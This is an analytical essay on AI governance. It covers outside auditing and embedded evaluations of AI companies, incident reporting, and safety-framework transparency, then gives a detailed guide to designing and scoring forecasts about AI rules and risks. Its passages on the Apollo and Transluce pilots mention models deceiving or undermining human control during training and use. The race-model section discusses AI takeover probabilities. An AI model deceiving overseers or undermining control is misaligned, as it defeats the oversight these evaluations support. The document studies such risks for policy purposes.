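Auditors can see confidential material and publish only their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of whole companies, covering security, internal use of models and how executives make safety decisions. Auditors would interview staff and examine records such as those showing how computing power is divided, so they could check much of what the law lets companies keep private.

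Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the proposal wants leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more and take less on trust. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to achieve either of the top two levels. Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand for them. The argument for outside auditing is still sound, because the public can't trust the result unless someone outside the company sees the evidence.

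OpenAI started a pilot in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

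Critics say this falls short of what OpenAI promised. Sam Altman spoke of "employee level" access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the pilot far more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet the pledge but welcomes it because OpenAI did it voluntarily. One especially useful term lets Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can judge how much to trust a reassuring finding.

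A voluntary arrangement still lets the company decide whom to admit and for how long. METR acknowledges that while writing its August report it worried that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, although it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

### Reports, whistleblowers and checkable claims

Mandatory incident reports are better for learning than for stopping an incident in progress. If OpenAI had been required to report the takeover of Artifactory that it found on 5 July, California's usual 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The EU Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on 10 July, leaving officials one day to understand the report and act on it before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. Near misses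 like this one are still worth reporting so that other companies can check their own systems for the same weakness.

Whistleblower protection can help employees reveal what a company has noticed but prefers not to report, but it would have been of limited use in the OpenAI dispute. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or inside the company, whereas much of Korbak's job was ordinary conversation with a private evaluator. The three researchers ask OpenAI for written rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help both sides, since OpenAI could also show more easily when someone had broken them.

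Vishwarupe and colleagues want the strength of a safety claim to depend on who can check it. Under their proposal for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, authors would normally publish everything needed to repeat a test. If publishing it were dangerous, they would show the material to confidential reviewers. If even that were impossible, they could describe the result but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. This is fair because it lets companies keep secrets without asking the public to accept undisclosed evidence as proof. However, it would not cover the many safety claims that companies announce in their own reports and never submit to a conference.

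The easiest remedy is for companies to publish a complete list of changes whenever they revise their safety frameworks. California requires a justification, but companies need not specify in it which promises they altered, and their own accounts left out most of the material changes that Zhu counted. A list would reveal no trade secrets, since the frameworks are already public.

To check a list of changes, readers also need the old text. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label. Anthropic's compliance framework has an itemised history of four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot confirm what changed. Rules that require companies to list changes should therefore also require them to keep every earlier version available.

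## Writing and scoring forecasts about rules and safety

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a forecast about AI safety came true. Forecasters can limit the problem by agreeing in advance on what they are predicting, when they will check, and who will decide the answer. They call that decision the question's resolution.

### Turning the claim into questions

Nobody could resolve a first-draft question such as "Will AI safety fall behind capabilities by 2028 because regulation is too light?" It gives no measure for "fall behind," "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year, and some people will call almost any regulation too light. The word "because" is the biggest problem, since the judge would have to know what would have happened under stricter rules.

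A better version drops the causal claim and asks separately whether safety measures keep pace with capabilities, whether rules become stricter, and whether countries coordinate. Cybersecurity suits the first question because AISI has reported when models first solved its Zero Energy range, and it also tests developers' safeguards by trying to break them.

| | Outcome | Stricter rules | Stronger coordination |
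|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will AISI's experts fail to get past the cyber safeguards of at least one model that can solve Zero Energy? | Will a US federal law let an agency block a frontier model that fails a safety test? | Will an agreement between the United States and China limit AI training? |
| Date | Model released in 2028, test published by 31 March 2029 | In force on 31 December 2027 | In force on 31 December 2027 |
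| Source | AISI's reports | The published statute | A text that both governments have published |
| Threshold | At least 40 hours of expert effort | Covers every model above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | A numerical limit, with inspectors from outside each country |
| Fallback judge | METR, then three experts named in advance | A lawyer named in advance | Three experts named in advance |

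A "no" to the outcome question would mean that the ability had existed for about two years without any safeguard holding up in a published test. The 40-hour figure is a judgement, and someone who thinks real attackers are more patient can use 400 hours instead. The law and the agreement have to be in force before 2028, so neither can be a response to a safeguard that fails during 2028.

The fallback judges also need instructions for what to do if AISI stops publishing these tests. Resolving the question as "no" would count a missing result as a failure. Cancelling the question avoids that error but could introduce another, because AISI might have stopped publishing for reasons connected with the results. The safest course is to cancel the question and ask separately whether AISI will publish such a test at all.

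Even a well-written forecasting question can mislead readers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the panel estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. The institute was right to apply its criterion as written, but anyone who sees only that the question is still open could wrongly conclude that no government has intervened.

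### What forecasters expect rules to achieve

The median expert on that panel gave a 25 percent chance of such a restriction by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. Experts who expected one early thought Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected one late thought restraint by companies would replace government action. The panel forecast only whether a restriction would exist, so its answers don't show whether one would make anyone safer.

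The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, does estimate a rule's effect. Gan's race model uses the paper's 18-month takeoff period at full speed and its 75 percent chance of catastrophe, here meaning an irreversible AI takeover. Under a safety-case regime, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work over a coming period, and the government would cap that risk. The paper estimates that this would lower the chance of takeover to around 40 percent, with the United States still ahead of China.

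The AI Futures Project offers these numbers "for the sake of example", and they are judgements rather than calculated results. Gan reports that the project's own median forecasts for the length of the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months. There is a one-in-ten chance that the period lasts more than 3.6 years in the fastest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the slowest.

Readers can at least check whether such figures fit together. The AI Futures Project equates the 40 percent with a risk of roughly 1 percent a month, assuming three companies. If each company runs that risk, the chance of avoiding a takeover for 17 months is

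0.99<sup>3 × 17</sup> ≈ 0.60,

which matches. But a cap on risk would probably lengthen the period, and the AI Futures Project thinks domestic rules could buy up to about a year. Over 30 months, 1 percent a month adds up to a 60 percent chance of takeover. The cap would have to be nearer 0.6 percent to keep the total at 40.

The event is also hard to define. A late threshold, such as a billion deaths, is clear, but governments might have lost the power to respond long before AI crossed it. An earlier threshold, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

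The 40 percent figure also assumes that the regime works well. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that it would. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors would rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Companies might then carry on as before, but with official approval. The post appeared on the AI Futures Project's own blog, so even people who agree about the danger are divided on this rule.

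A cap on computing power is simpler to forecast. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of companies' computing power from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly argues that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an international agreement. He reads Amodei as thinking that a domestic slowdown could be enough. Each side could show how much they disagree by estimating the probability of takeover with only a domestic slowdown and with an international agreement.

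Forecasts about biological risk use a more systematic method. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' median answers.

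| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and a screening law | 0.4% |

The last row gives the forecast risk if developers keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and the law requires synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This is encouraging evidence that rules can help, but the 0.4 percent figure doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the law.

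The same study shows that informed people can badly misjudge capabilities. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Their estimates of what safeguards achieve could be equally far off and are much harder to check.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar estimates using a model built from historical cases and expert judgement. If AI let an extra 10 percent of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians. The agreement between the two projects is only somewhat reassuring, because both depend on the opinions of a small field.

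The monthly panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts it at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Forecasters who imagine slow progress may be imagining a technology that turned out to be difficult, rather than an easy one held back by law, so the gap doesn't show that a rule which slowed AI would cut the risk by four-fifths.

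Another exercise counts against the idea that strict rules help. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, experts considered eleven kinds of policy and were not very optimistic about any. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions as among the least promising. The ratings cover both desirability and feasibility, so a low rating may mean that the experts doubted a strict law could pass, not that they expected it to fail once in force.

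Prediction markets, where people bet on events, could in principle supply a running estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that much of the money goes to sports, while many of the most important questions are long-term, conditional or hard to resolve. Questions about AI rules tend to be all three.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event happens. Comparing the forecast chance of a large safety lag with a law and without it can make a helpful law look harmful, or a harmful one look helpful, even if both forecasts are perfect.

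Suppose a serious AI incident has a 50 percent chance of happening. A law passes with 80 percent probability after an incident and 20 percent otherwise. Without the law, the chance that safety measures lag far behind capabilities (a large lag) is 70 percent after an incident and 30 percent otherwise. The law lowers each of these chances by 10 percentage points. The table shows the expected results across 100 possible futures.

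| | Law passes | Futures with a large lag | No law | Futures with a large lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 40 | 24 | 10 | 7 |
| No incident | 10 | 2 | 40 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 26 (52%) | 50 | 19 (38%) |

A large lag is 14 percentage points more likely in futures with the law than in futures without it, even though the law makes a large lag less likely in every row. This is because the law mostly passes in futures that have had an incident, where the lag tends to be large anyway. The law's effect is the difference between passing it in all 100 futures, which would produce 40 large lags, and passing it in none, which would produce 50.

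Dynomight makes the same point in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, using the example of a climate treaty. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a treaty, its signing is evidence that emissions have risen, even if the treaty has no effect on them. The problem applies to panels as much as to markets. Some members of the monthly panel expected warning events to lead governments to impose protective rules, which is the pattern in the table.

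Governments may also know things that forecasters don't. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a later essay by Dynomight, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's warning that a decision can reveal information that only the decision-makers had. California officials will read confidential summaries of the risks from unreleased models. If the state suddenly passed a much stricter law, outsiders would have good reason to raise their estimate of the danger, and this would make the law look worse in a conditional forecast.

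Hanson still defends using these forecasts to make decisions. He argues that prices settle on whichever estimate wins bets, and that decision-makers want that estimate. This may be a fair answer for someone who has to choose with the same information as the market, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether laws shorten the lag.

Dynomight considers several repairs, all borrowed from statistics.

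- *Use timing.* The questions proposed above do this by setting the law's deadline before the outcome period. That rules out the outcome causing the law, but an incident in 2027 could still cause both the law and a large lag in 2028.
- *Ask separately for futures with and without an incident.* In the example, this gives 60 against 70 percent and 20 against 30, which recovers the law's true effect. It works only if forecasters think of every important common cause. They must also count only incidents from before the law, because a good law may prevent later ones, and holding those fixed would hide its benefit.
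- *Look for near-chance decisions.* Hanson has suggested markets that count only if a vote is very close, so that luck largely decides the result. Few AI bills will end that way, and a narrowly passed law may be weaker than a popular one.
- *Randomise.* No legislature will pass a safety law by lottery, but a regulator could draw lots to decide which model releases get an extra audit.

Letting the forecast choose the law can also reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a legislature promises to pass whichever of two bills has the higher forecast of success. A bettor is sure that Bill A has a 60 percent chance of working. Bill B has a 59 percent chance of being excellent and is otherwise useless. A is slightly better, but the bettor should pay more for B, because if B is useless, other bettors may find out and push its price down. The legislature would then pass A, and everyone who bet on B would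 get a refund. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) confirms that always choosing the option with the best forecast can destroy the incentive to forecast honestly.

### The Brier score and wrong resolutions

The usual way to grade a probability *p* is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they really believe, which is the main attraction of the method.

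That attraction disappears if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge gets 20 percent of resolutions wrong, in both directions. A forecaster who is 90 percent sure of an event then expects a "yes" with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

and does best by reporting 74 percent. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and faces an error rate *e* should report *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*q*, which pulls every forecast towards 50 percent.

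Wrong resolutions also make forecasting skill harder to detect. With a perfect judge, well-founded forecasts of 90 percent average 0.09, which is 0.16 better than always answering 50 percent. With the careless judge, even the adjusted forecasts average 0.19, an advantage of less than 0.06. Researchers would need many more questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and there are few to ask about AI rules.

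Hidden outcomes mostly bias resolutions toward "no", because a question resolves that way if the incident stays secret. If only 30 percent of incidents become public, a forecaster who is 90 percent sure that one will happen should report 27 percent. If a disclosure law doubles the share that becomes public, the forecaster should report 54 percent, despite still being 90 percent sure that an incident will happen.

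The Brier score also barely distinguishes between forecasts of very rare events. If no epidemic occurs in 2028, the forecasts of 1.25 and 0.4 percent from the study of biological risk will score 0.00016 and 0.00002, a negligible difference. Even at 1.25 percent a year, we would expect only one such epidemic in 80 years. And when forecasters give one probability with a law and another without it, only the forecast that matches what happened to the law can be scored, so the predicted effect of the law can't be.

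### Outcomes that stay hidden

If nobody can observe the safety lag directly, forecasters can predict several proxies, observable quantities that should move with it. These could include the time AISI's testers need to break a safeguard and the cybercrime losses the FBI reports every year. The median expert on the monthly panel expects those losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If three proxies each mislead 20 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, at least two of them will mislead at the same time only about 10 percent of the time. But if all three depend on what companies choose to disclose, they may all mislead at the same time, and using three is then no better than using one.

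Expert panels can judge evidence that no single number captures, and some members could see confidential material. But members may share assumptions, or know which answer would help their cause. Some questions ask forecasters what share of a panel will later choose a particular description of events. The answer is not a probability, because a forecaster who is certain that 30 percent will choose it and one who thinks this only slightly more likely than not would both answer 30 percent.

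Researchers can also grade forecasters before the outcome is known by comparing their answers with those of their peers. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that this avoids the luck of single events. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include it among five kinds of evidence for finding skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve. This method fails when the crowd is wrong. For example, a virologist who correctly predicted that AI would match top teams in 2025 would have scored badly against colleagues who expected it after 2030.

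Paying people by this kind of method needs an even stronger assumption. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that markets which settle without anyone checking the outcome get traders to report truthfully only if the traders have a common prior, meaning they would all hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. People often still disagree about AI risk after reading the same reports.

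Sometimes it is best to wait before scoring a forecast. Suppose forecasters had been asked whether more than 100 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A judge at the end of July would probably have answered no, but after METR's report of 26 August the answer was clearly yes. Question writers can allow for late evidence by setting one date for the event and a later one for the judgement. However, the answer may then come too late to influence the next law, and evidence can disappear in the meantime, as Zhu found when companies replaced old versions of their safety frameworks.

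Checking a random sample of forecasts is a compromise between waiting to check them all and checking none. *Replication Markets* (2020) deals with bets on whether scientific findings will hold up when most of them will never be tested again. One solution is to test each study with a probability of 5 percent and multiply the payoffs on the tested ones by 20, which gives bettors a reason to take every question seriously. An auditor with access to AI companies could check forecasts about internal incidents in the same way. At a 5 percent rate, however, there is a 36 percent chance that none of 20 forecasts would be checked, so a small set needs a much higher rate.

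### A checklist for readers

- Does the question give an event, a deadline, a source and a threshold, and name someone to decide if the source fails?
- Would a person who disagrees with the forecaster resolve it the same way?
- Does "no" mean that the event didn't happen, or only that nobody reported it?
- Is the number a forecast or an illustration, and who produced it by what method?
- Do the forecaster's figures agree with each other over the whole period?
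- If the forecast is conditional on a law or treaty, what else would probably be different in a world that adopted it?
- Does the forecast assume that the rule works as intended, or does it allow for weak enforcement?
- How often is the judge likely to be wrong, and in which direction?
- Could all the proxies be wrong for the same reason?
- Has the forecaster done well on questions about AI that have already resolved?
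- Which result, by which date, would count against the forecaster's view?
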